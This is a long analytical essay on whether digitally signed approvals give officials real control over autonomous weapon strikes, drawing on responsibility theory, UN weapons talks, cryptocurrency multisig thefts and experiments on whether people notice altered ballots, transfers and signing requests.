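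A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on a compromised computer. The blog Financial Cryptography (2006) discussed an English case about an e-mail that offered a personal guarantee but had no name at the end. The judge held that the address the software automatically inserted at the top was not a signature. The blog concluded that the technology "cannot and will not show intent" and that digital signatures can never be signatures on their own. Even a perfect device records only that certain words appeared and that somebody then entered a PIN and pressed a button.

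In *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Schneier, the writer Peter Wayner (2000) objected that ink signatures would fail such a strict test too. People trace signatures, paste them onto other papers and slip new pages into contracts. The law accepts even an X from someone who can't read, if that person meant to be bound by it. Courts have to infer that intention from the circumstances, and a trusted display would give them better evidence of it, particularly if refusing an order on the device were as easy as approving it.

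An official who signed on a trusted display couldn't easily blame the computer, but could still say "I saw it and didn't take it in". Wayner's reply therefore supports the view that the order binds the official, but not that the official thought about it. Experiments on how often people miss errors give more direct evidence about whether officials think about what they sign.

### What control over a weapon requires

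Autonomous weapons widen the gap between approval and control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating one may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when or where. In the 2010s the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the demand for *meaningful human control*, the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so be morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the phrase, but there was no detailed theory of what it meant.

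Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply a definition of meaningful human control. They began with the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it is their own and can respond to good reasons for acting differently. Someone with a severe fear of going outdoors may see a person in the street who needs help and know they should help, but be unable to leave the house, so their behaviour doesn't respond to a reason they accept.

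Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

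The last premise of the sceptical argument is that a faithful display satisfies neither condition. Showing words accurately doesn't make a drone respond to reasons or teach an official how the drone works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also deny that being "in the loop" is enough, because a person there may lack the information or options to affect the outcome. They borrow an example from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of someone "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

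The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement "there are civilians near the target". A system tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were true, the system would find that P is true.
- If P were false, the system would not find that P is true.

Both must hold in a wide enough range of situations, including ones that never arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave correct answers by tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. They don't demand perfection, and accept that people may have to set a threshold for a system's reliability.

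Suppose the twelve drones destroy eight air-defence radars and harm nothing else. The attack might still fail the tracking condition. If the recognition software picks out any lorry with a dish on its roof, the drones avoided hitting a weather lorry only because none was there. The trusted display would have shown "Radar vehicles" in either case.

Tracing fails in a different way. A drunk driver who cannot steer at the moment of a crash is still responsible, because the crash traces back to the decision to drink. With a weapon, the trail may lead to an engineer, a commander or several other people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a gap when nobody on the trail has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. For example, an engineer might know that version 7 of the software confuses radars in heavy rain, but assume that using it safely is the commander's job. The approver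 would then accept that job and sign the order without having heard of the problem.

### Approving plans without checking every detail

Defenders of signed approval can reply that commanders have always approved plans they couldn't verify in detail. A general who approves an air campaign doesn't inspect every bomb fuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that Mark Roorda made a similar case for autonomous weapons. He argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use such a weapon only where it can behave as they intend, and that if they use it elsewhere, the blame traces back to their decision. Mary Ellen O'Connell and Peter Asaro disagree, and want a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack.

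Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept part of Roorda's case. People can control an event from a distance and through machines, and an established system of duties helps to make someone responsible. So they wouldn't rule out an approver who signs at 05:35 for a strike at 08:00. But they doubt that today's procedures are enough. They cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including:

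- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be in the area;
- whether it can comply with the law of war in that particular place;
- whether the mission needs closer human supervision;
- whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately;
- whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
- how well its operators are trained.

A procedure can require a general to consider all of this, but it can't ensure that the general is able to.

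The history of command also supports Roorda less than it seems to. Commanders could leave details to subordinates because those subordinates usually knew the purpose of the plan, could recognise a school when they saw one, and could face trial for an unlawful attack. The drones have a class number and recognition software instead. Roorda's reply shows that an approver need not personally verify everything, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't claim otherwise. Their tracking condition is met only if the drones can respond to the facts about as well as the people they replace.

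A display can do a little more for tracing. Van den Hoven argues that before pilots rely on a cockpit system, they have a duty to check that it will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else check. Designers have a duty to make the check possible. A screen that marks "Radar vehicles" as a judgment by the software, and shows test results for version 7, would help an approver make this check. An approver without the training to interpret those results would learn little from them.

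The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track, so two people can accept it and still disagree about whether a given weapon is under control. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier to apply. Control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both of the theory's conditions, and would then be both in control and guilty.

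### What governments have agreed about control

Diplomats have debated similar questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records one of them, whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. An approver who signs the drone order would be exercising this indirect kind of control.

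By July 2026, a draft from the treaty's expert group required human judgment and control, as well as weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep both requirements. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls testing and predictability essential to meaningful human control. On this view, an official can't control a weapon by approving its use if nobody can predict what it will do.

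The group agreed on a final, non-binding text in early September. The text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

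The loss may be smaller than that list suggests. In an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair says the text is still based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. At the same meeting, Russia says states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says the wording sets no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

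A government that reads the text this way could present a signature on a trusted display as its chosen form of human control, even if the approver had little idea how the weapon would behave. The signature could make that control look stronger than it is. The government would still have to obey the existing law of war, which prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the November review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement.

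### The approver as a crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb blame, even if they had limited control over what the system did. According to EPIC's summary of Elish's work, however, the moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This can happen by accident or by design.

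Elish draws the idea from high-profile accidents and the press coverage that followed. One is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish worries that attention to the last people at the controls can obscure the choices of those who designed the system and put them in that position.

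Applied to a signed order, the argument has three premises:

1. When an attack goes wrong, investigators and the public look for a responsible person.
2. The signature gives them the approver's name, although the approver may have had little control over what went wrong.
3. The people with more influence, such as those who built the software or set the approver's workload, may have signed nothing.

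A faithful display makes this worse. Suppose the drones hit the weather lorry. The device can prove that the approver saw "Radar vehicles", scrolled to the end and pressed the button after 70 seconds. It has no comparable record of the manager who accepted the software's error rate or the general who assigned one official to twenty orders a night. Supporters of signing devices like that an approver can't easily disown an order, but a sceptic with Elish's concerns sees this as the main danger.

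Comparing approvers to commanders also does little to justify holding approvers responsible. Armed forces hold commanders responsible for events they didn't personally control, but commanders normally have some power over their unit's training, equipment and discipline, while an approver may only be able to approve or reject an order.

The best reply to this argument is that one of those buttons refuses the order. If the executing system rejects every unsigned order, an approver can stop an attack before it starts by refusing. That gives them much more control than someone who only watches a machine work. It is fair to blame an official for approving an order they should have refused, such as one whose area included a town, but less fair to blame them because the software mistook one lorry for another, unless they had good reason to expect the mistake. Refusing would have prevented that strike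 too, but only by cancelling the whole mission.

Officials must also be able to use their power to refuse. An official who gets five minutes to read an order that takes 25 can refuse it for lack of time, but might soon lose the job by doing so every night. Threshold approval also weakens each person's veto. If an order needs three signatures out of five, it takes three refusals to stop it. The three who sign are on record as approving the attack, though any one of them could have refused without preventing it if another approver was willing to sign.

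### What the sceptics would accept

Many of these objections are to relying on a display alone. Schneier would accept a trusted device for showing what Alice signed, and he notes that people use notaries when a signature is not enough. Similarly, a second officer could ask the approver to explain the order in their own words before signing it. The second officer's statement would be evidence that the approver understood the order, which the device can't provide.

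Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that highly autonomous weapons could be under meaningful human control if technology and institutions advance and the weapons are used in the right kind of operation. They want commanders to have enough training and experience to know a weapon's limits and feel responsible for its actions. They also suggest changing the environment so that a machine meets fewer situations it can't handle, for example by building a separate lane to keep driverless cars away from cyclists. The nearest military equivalent might be to use the drones only in an area that civilians have left.

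*Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that users need a functional understanding of a system to have that control.

The ICRC wants restrictions on the weapons themselves. Besides requiring testing in realistic and variable conditions, it would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The invented order could meet the last condition if "Radar vehicles" meant military radars and the drones could reliably tell them from other vehicles. The ICRC would reject an order to attack "enemy fighters" however clearly the screen displayed it.

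Elish's argument suggests a different remedy, which is to make other people sign too. The engineer who approved version 7 could sign its test results and known weaknesses. The officer who set the deadline could sign for the time allowed, and the device could record an approver's reasons for refusing. Investigators would then have several names and decisions to examine, instead of only the name on the order.

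Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention critics, including the Holy See, who think it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a person lives or dies. Even a perfect display would not answer this objection, because it would only give the approver an accurate description of something these critics think nobody should approve.

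## Can approvers rely on the screen?

Supporters of a signing device claim that its screen will show what its key signs even if a hostile state controls the computer next to it. Cryptocurrency thefts provide the best public evidence on this claim, because state hackers have repeatedly defeated schemes that required several people to approve each transaction. Thieves took about $235 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024, about $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital that October, and about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The US government has blamed North Korea for all three.

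### Early attacks on signing software

Researchers demonstrated the basic weakness more than twenty years earlier. In 2001, Spalka, Cremers and Langweg reported in *Protecting the Creation of Digital Signatures with Trusted Computing Platform Technology* that almost none of the signing software they surveyed defended itself against malicious programs on the same computer. Basic attacks worked against a product they considered a market leader. Its maker replied that users were responsible for keeping such programs off their computers. *How to unwittingly sign non-repudiable documents with Java applications* describes a similar attack on signing programs written in Java.

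Spalka and colleagues considered a separate device with its own screen, which a German company expected to cost a little under €5,000. It would expose any change to the document, provided the user read the document, and they called a "lazy user" the device's weakest component. It could also display only a few file formats and would be expensive to update.

They preferred to make the ordinary computer safer. A protected chip would check at start-up that nobody had altered the operating system. The user would save each document to storage that allowed no later changes, and only then open the signing program. Malicious software couldn't identify which documents were worth altering, and if it altered all of them, it would soon be detected.

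This is a reasonable defence against a criminal who attacks thousands of strangers, but a state that has chosen one approver already knows which documents matter. The code that deceived Bybit's signers acted only when a transaction came from one of two accounts, one of which was Bybit's.

### What the signers saw

All three companies used Safe's shared wallets. In each theft, the signers thought they were approving ordinary business, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the company's account or programs.

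Bybit moved ether, Ethereum's currency, from its offline reserve to an account for daily use every two or three weeks. On 21 February 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to sign one of these transfers. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), which carries a *New York Times* interview with Zhou, says he approved it from his home in Singapore. Cyfrin describes the arrangement as requiring three of six possible signatures.

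According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers first tricked a developer at Safe and stole temporary keys to Safe's cloud storage. They then altered the web page where Bybit's executives approved transfers. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that the security firm Sygnia found the altered code on every computer the signers used, but found no break-in at Bybit. Two minutes after the theft, the attackers put clean code back.

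Zhou had checked the web address, which was correct because the attackers had changed the genuine page. CertiK, another security firm, reports that the page also showed the correct destination. Zhou then signed with a Ledger, a make of hardware wallet. In a livestream summarised by CriptoNoticias, he said its screen showed a block of code instead of a clear destination, and that he had checked the code, but not in full detail. Half an hour later his staff found the ether was gone.

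He might have approved the transaction even if he had checked it more carefully. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared the genuine transaction with the substitute on a Trezor, a rival device that can show this kind of data in labelled fields. The two looked much alike. Even a signer who spotted the 1 in the "operation" field and knew what it meant might have approved the substitute, because Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction of the same type in January.

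Radiant Capital's *Post-mortem* says attackers compromised the devices of its core developers, whose screens showed legitimate transactions while malicious ones ran in the background. The developers had taken the usual precautions. Radiant says they simulated the transactions, checked the data and found no obvious discrepancies, in an update quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. The security firm Halborn explains that the hardware wallets received the malicious transactions, and that blind signing kept the reviewers from noticing. Collins (2025), in *How To Verify Safe Multi-Sig Wallet Signatures*, says the signers didn't know how to verify what they were signing.

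The WazirX case is harder to judge because the two companies involved blame each other. The account needed four of six signatures. WazirX's staff held five of the keys, and the sixth belonged to Liminal, the company whose web page they used to manage the account. Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* blames three WazirX computers. It says two employees each tried to create an ordinary payment, and each time the data that came back differed from what Liminal had sent. Liminal rejected both attempts, but the attackers kept the signatures. They got a third when another employee tried to approve a real payment, and Liminal's own key then supplied the fourth.

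In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, WazirX says the information on Liminal's interface did not match what WazirX staff signed. Fortune India reports that Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm hired by WazirX, found no evidence of compromise on the three WazirX laptops. Inc42 reports that Grant Thornton, hired by Liminal, found no evidence that the attack came from Liminal's web application. Since each review found no evidence against the company that paid for it, outsiders still can't tell which computer was at fault.

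| | WazirX | Radiant Capital | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer screen | An ordinary payment | A legitimate transaction | The expected transfer |
| Signing device | Not established | Data the signers couldn't interpret | A block of code |
| Signatures needed | 4 of 6, one of them automatic | 3 of 11 | 3 of 6 |
| Link that failed first | Disputed | Developers' computers | Safe's web page |

### Accurate screens that nobody could read

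Bybit's executives read a false web page, but the Ledger's screen was probably accurate. The device received the attackers' transaction and signed it, and none of the investigators reported that it displayed anything else. The screens on Radiant's devices were probably accurate too. Liminal's account doesn't describe what the small screens showed at WazirX, so we don't know whether they were accurate.

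The Bybit theft succeeded even though the signing devices' protected hardware was working properly, which suggests that a trusted display is of little use until it shows something the signer can understand. In Blockworks' *Bybit attack shows ‘fundamental’ need for institutional-grade security*, Ledger's technology chief, Charles Guillemet, compared blind signing to signing blank cheques. His company sells the alternative, but the evidence supports him. The same article says Ledger had removed blind signing in June 2024, yet Zhou's Ledger showed him unreadable code eight months later. The Clear Signing standard is the industry's main response.

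Rivas and colleagues suggest another remedy, giving the account fewer powers. Bybit only needed to send money, but its Safe account also accepted the kind of instruction the attackers used. A simpler account could have shown each transfer in plain words and would have had no instruction for handing over control.

The format for drone orders should have the same restriction. An order to strike radar vehicles shouldn't have a field that can change who may sign orders or which software the drones run. Armed forces sometimes need to make those changes, but they could use a separate, slower procedure. Radiant now delays any adjustment to its programs by 72 hours, so people have time to spot one they didn't intend. A new signing key could usually wait that long, even though a strike planned for 06:00 couldn't.

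The thefts don't show whether a state could falsify the display on the signing device itself. The attackers at Bybit and Radiant apparently never had to try, because the signers approved transactions they couldn't read.

### Three approvers and one web page

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all of Bybit's signers used the same compromised page. Approval by three executives therefore gave no more protection against a false display than approval by one.

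Radiant's arrangement was better in one way, because the attackers had to compromise several people's computers. But Halborn notes that they could choose their targets from eleven possible signers. Adding approvers without raising the number of required signatures can therefore help an attacker.

Liminal's key added little protection at WazirX, though it looked like the most independent of the four because it belonged to another company and sat in separate hardware. Liminal says this key adds the final signature once enough valid ones arrive from the client. Its automatic policy check didn't help, because the attackers had filled the fields it examined with details from a legitimate transaction. The fourth signature therefore showed only that there were already three, and the same would be true if a military lawyer signed every order that three commanders had signed.

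Armed forces could measure this weakness by counting the fewest separate things an attacker must control to get a false order accepted. The count was one at Bybit (the web page), probably three at Radiant (three computers), and one or three at WazirX, depending on which company's account is right. With five approvers using five secure devices, the count for the drone order would still be one if every device took its descriptor from the same unprotected server.

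Failed attempts to sign also deserve more attention. Halborn says occasional failures were normal at Radiant, so the attackers could collect signatures without arousing suspicion. Two employees at WazirX also saw error messages. An error on a web page doesn't cancel a signature that has already left the device. If the signed data doesn't match the order that the staff sent, the system should suspend the approver's key until someone has examined the equipment, rather than invite the approver to try again.

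### Different makers and second channels

According to Coinlive, Safe recommended after the Radiant theft that groups of signers use devices from different makers, such as Ledger and Trezor. An attacker who found a flaw in one maker's devices would then control only some of the signatures.

If an order needs three signatures out of five and the five devices come from two makers, one maker must have supplied at least three of them. A flaw in that maker's devices would be enough to get a false order approved. To prevent this, the force could buy from three makers, with no more than two devices from each, or it could require at least one signature from each of two makes.

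Either choice takes money and time, because the force would have to test and maintain several products, each with its own software for turning an order into text. If one screen showed "8 munitions" and another showed "80", the approvers would have to stop, even if the cause was a harmless bug. Devices from different makers may also contain the same chip or the same flawed piece of free software. If the first device shows a hash, adding a second that also shows a hash doesn't make the order easier to read.

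Approvers can also check the order over a second channel. Collins describes a tool that calculates the hash of a Safe transaction separately, so that the signer can compare it with the hash on the device. This comparison would probably have exposed the substitution at Bybit, since Rivas and colleagues think Safe's server still held the expected transfer while the devices received a different one. The tool has to run on a computer the attacker doesn't control, and it needs accurate details of the intended transaction.

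Approvers also have to compare the whole hash. If they check only the first four and last four of its 64 characters, an attacker could keep changing an unimportant detail of a false order until those eight characters matched. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁸ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, and finding a match might take an ordinary computer a few hours.

Most people would find it easier to compare words. A second officer at another site could open the signed order on a different make of device and read its terms to the approver over a secure telephone line. The executing system would wait for the second officer's signature before acting. The check might take two minutes for the short drone order, but it needs another trained person and a line that works under jamming.

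Spalka and colleagues describe a version that needs no second device. A trusted server checks the signature and sends the signed text back in code, and the user decodes it by hand. Computer science students decoded about 15 characters a minute, and other people about half that. A 300-character order would take most officials about 40 minutes. Spalka and colleagues say they found no signing method harder to use.

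### Attacks on the device itself

An enemy might put far more effort into attacking a military signing device than thieves put into attacking a hardware wallet, and could start with the manufacturer. Blockworks reports that attackers phished a former Ledger employee in 2023, got into the system the company used to distribute some of its code, and stole about $600,000 from users. They did this by altering software that websites used to connect to Ledger's devices, and did not need to touch the devices.

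Other attacks have reached the hardware. In 2018 Saleem Rashid showed that someone could run altered software on the Ledger Nano S. The device kept its keys in a secure chip, but an ordinary chip controlled the screen and buttons, so the screen was less well protected than the keys. An approver needs both to be equally well protected. The secure chip was supposed to check the ordinary one, but it relied on the ordinary chip to report its own contents. Ledger released a fix.

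A buyer may also receive a counterfeit device. In 2023 the security firm Kaspersky examined a fake Trezor that had looked and worked normally until its owner's money disappeared. Somebody had replaced the main chip and its software before the sale. An armed force can reduce this risk by buying directly from the maker, opening a random sample of devices, and checking cryptographically that every device came from the right factory. The cryptographic check offers little protection if the attacker works at the factory.

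Attackers could also use software updates to get in. Makers sign their updates so that devices will reject software from anyone else, but this doesn't help if an attacker gets into the maker's own systems. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden code in properly signed updates from SolarWinds, whose network software many US agencies used. About 18,000 customers had installed them. But refusing all updates would leave known flaws unfixed. Two organisations could build each update separately from the same source code and check that the results were identical. The force could also install each update on one approver's device weeks before the others, so that a bad update wouldn't reach every approver at once.

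Certification helps, but evaluators examine a particular version of a device against a stated level of attack, and they can miss things. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips in roughly three-quarters of a million Estonian identity cards had generated weak keys, so someone with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one. Estonia suspended the affected certificates until people had updated their cards. The flaw did not involve a screen, but it was in key generation, a function evaluators had approved the chips to perform.

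### Would military equipment do better?

Armed forces have some advantages over a cryptocurrency exchange. They can vet their suppliers, lock devices in a guarded room and keep them off the internet. They can also design their own order format without having to support thousands of existing programs.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Pentagon testers, often using fairly simple tools, had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems they tested during development between 2012 and 2017. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens and manipulate the system. A third made a message appear telling operators to insert two quarters to continue.

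That message was a joke, but it shows that outsiders could put false text on a military screen. Program officials told the auditors they believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. Staff in one program had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier test had found. When the office reviewed the subject again in 2021, it found more testing and better access to experts, but some contracts still had no clear cybersecurity requirements.

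These tests are old, and they covered large systems with a lot of software. A small device that reads one format should be much easier to defend. The audits are more worrying for the system that executes the order, which has to check the signature before obeying. An attacker with full control of that system could make it skip the check. The drones would then follow the attacker's instructions, even though the approver's screen was accurate and the signature was valid.

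### Testing the complete chain

A published attack test could settle much of this. The testers would try to make the executing system accept an order that the approvers had not knowingly approved. The test would have to cover everything from the staff officer's computer to the drones, because Bybit's devices might have passed a test of the devices alone on the day of the theft.

The testers should start with the source code and control of the staff's computers, since a capable state might obtain both. In a second round, they could also tamper with one device before delivery, or with one update. Real officers should decide which orders to approve, under their usual deadlines and without knowing which are false. If the device shows a false order accurately but in a form the officers can't read, the testers should count that as a display failure.

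The results would be most useful if they listed every component the testers had to compromise. Supporters of signing devices would have strong evidence if the testers succeeded only after subverting devices from two different makers. If the testers got in through a descriptor or the executing system, a better screen would be the wrong thing to spend money on. Failure after six months wouldn't prove the chain safe, because an intelligence service could spend years attacking it.

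No armed force appears to have published a test like this for signed orders. Some may have run one in secret, and they would have good reason to hide flaws they have not fixed. They could still publish the test's rules and how many attempts were made and succeeded, then release the technical details after fixing the flaws.

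## Do approvers notice a wrong order?

An officer can read a wrong order on an accurate screen and still sign it. There seems to be no public experiment with real military orders, but researchers have altered ballots and bank transfers, or shown wallet users dangerous requests, and counted how many people missed the problem. The share ranged from about 1% to more than 90%, depending largely on whether people were looking for an error and had something to compare the screen with.

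### Six signing requests on two screens

Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, compared an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet screen with one that explained each request. They recruited 128 people who had used such wallets and gave each person six signing requests in random order on a simulator. Half saw a copy of the standard screen from MetaMask, a popular wallet. The other half saw the same screen with an extra panel that stated in plain English what the signature would do and rated the request as low (green), medium (yellow) or high (red) risk. Participants had no time limit and could not lose real money.

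The two high-risk requests were an unlimited approval, which lets another program spend all of a user's holdings of a token, and a phishing request that looked like an ordinary transfer.

| Request | Risk | Signed on the ordinary screen | Signed on the explained screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online community | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
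| Move tokens to another blockchain | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited approval | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan counted an answer as correct if it matched the risk, such as signing a low-risk request or refusing a high-risk one. Average accuracy was 67.9% with the ordinary screen and 84.2% with the explained one. Users of the explained screen also rated the work as less mentally demanding, at 42.6 out of 100 against 67.8. They signed far more of the safe requests, so the screen didn't simply scare them into refusing everything. But it deterred many of them from moving tokens to another blockchain, which is a common transaction.

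The published statistics are inconsistent. Qin and Duan report 128 valid responses, but their main test of accuracy implies about 104 participants, another test implies 103, and the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51 people. They don't explain the difference. In the text, they report that users took 53.6 seconds per request with the explained screen and 46.8 with the ordinary one, but the averages in their table of times are 53.5 and 52.5. They also write that both groups were over 85% accurate on low- and medium-risk requests, although users of the ordinary screen signed only about 60% of the low-risk ones.

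The result for unlimited approvals is still convincing. On the ordinary screen, 19 of 52 people signed, compared with 5 of 51 on the explained one. The result for phishing is weaker, since 17 people signed on the ordinary screen and 9 on the explained one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time.

Three-quarters of these users had used a wallet for more than a year, and two-thirds had a background in information technology. In one of Qin and Duan's preliminary studies, 30 people, most of them also experienced, looked at ordinary screens. Twelve signed an unlimited approval and thirteen signed one for a limited amount, so the group hardly distinguished between the two. Only 13 of the 128 people in the main study used hardware wallets, so the results provide little evidence about people who are used to checking a separate device.

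All the explanations in the study were true. An approver given a false descriptor would see an equally clear explanation of the wrong order, and might trust it more than raw data. One participant worried about this and said a wrong explanation would be worse than none. The study did not test whether that is right.

The study also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the coloured labels, which participants mentioned more than anything else. This matters for military orders because a program can easily recognise an unlimited approval as dangerous, but every strike order is dangerous. If somebody moves the boundary of the drone order to include a town, the type of order stays the same. The device could put a red label on any area that contains a town, but its designers would have to think of that rule in advance. If they hadn't anticipated a mistake, the approver would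 have to notice that the order was wrong.

### Bank transfers with the wrong account number

Some banks used to ask customers to make this kind of comparison for every transfer. The bank texted the customer the account number and a one-time code, and the customer was supposed to check the number before typing the code into the website. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) found that this kind of check stopped some attacks but not others.

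The experiment used a simulated bank at the Queensland University of Technology. Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers* reports that the system worked technically, but customers failed to notice when the account number in the message was not the one they intended. According to iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error*, attacks succeeded in 21% of cases when they changed five or more digits and in 61% when they changed only one.

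*User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016), a presentation about WYSIWYS in banking, treats the 21% as proof that such a check is not secure at all. That seems too harsh for a bank. If a thief altered a hundred transfers in the obvious way, about 79 customers would notice, and their calls would soon alert the bank. But an enemy might alter only one military order, and a warning after the strike could help investigators but would be too late to stop the drones.

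The difference between 21% and 61% is another reason to show the area on a map instead of as coordinates, though people can also miss a small change in a boundary.

### Ballots with one wrong vote

Ballot-marking devices, which many US polling places use, give voters a similar task. The voter chooses candidates on a touch screen, the machine prints a paper ballot, and the voter can check it before feeding it into a scanner. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two Michigan libraries. They modified real voting machines to print one wrong choice on every ballot, and told the 241 participants that the study was about how easy the machines were to use.

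Of the 91 people who got no reminder, 40% looked at their printed ballot and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. A sign above the scanner with a reminder to check the ballot made no real difference, and 11 of the 30 people in that group didn't notice it. A spoken reminder before voting did no better. Reminders given after the ballot had printed raised the reporting rate to about 14%.

Error reporting improved most when voters had a list of the candidates they were supposed to choose and a poll worker asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection. In that group, 18 of 21 people reported the error. With the same list but only a remark that the paper ballot was the official record, 5 of 13 did. These groups were small, but the first did far better than the groups without a list.

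People who noticed an error took an average of 121 seconds between printing the ballot and submitting it, compared with 43 seconds for the others. Real voters may be quicker still. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study by Richard DeMillo, Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks at a real polling place. Half the voters didn't inspect their ballots, and the rest looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds.

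Other researchers think these results reflect people's habits more than their abilities. In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) ran a mock election with 108 people. Of those who examined their ballots, 76% found the changes. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people to look for differences and let them keep their lists of candidates. The participants made four errors in 1,440 contests.

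That gives an accuracy of 99.8%, but most of those contests had no error to find. The design implies about 224 altered votes, of which people missed only three, or 1.3%. They took an average of 57 seconds to check a ballot with five contests and 226 seconds for one with forty. The drone order has six parts, so an official with an accurate list might check it in a minute or two.

Bernhard and colleagues' results suggest that the device should ask a specific question just before the approver signs. "Have you compared the area with the commander's map?" would probably work better than a permanent notice telling people to read carefully. Making an approver scroll to the end is more like the notice, since people can scroll without comparing anything.

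The approver also has to compare the order with what they meant. Of the 34 people with a list, eight voted differently from it, and only one of those eight noticed the error. An approver would need a reliable record of the intended limits that did not come through the same computer as the order.

The device could do some of the comparing. Before showing the order, it could ask the approver to type the maximum number of munitions, then reject an order with a higher number. This would catch an order for eighty munitions in place of eight, even if the approver was tired. But it works only if the approver already knows what the number should be. Unlike a voter, who chose the candidates moments earlier, an official may first learn about an attack from the staff's proposal and have little to compare it against.

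### Cadets who took advice from an algorithm

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a computer. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that automation bias varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI, and that a little knowledge could make people overconfident.

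In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Each cadet then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also gone to university.

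In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the rates for only the trials in which the AI was wrong, which were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

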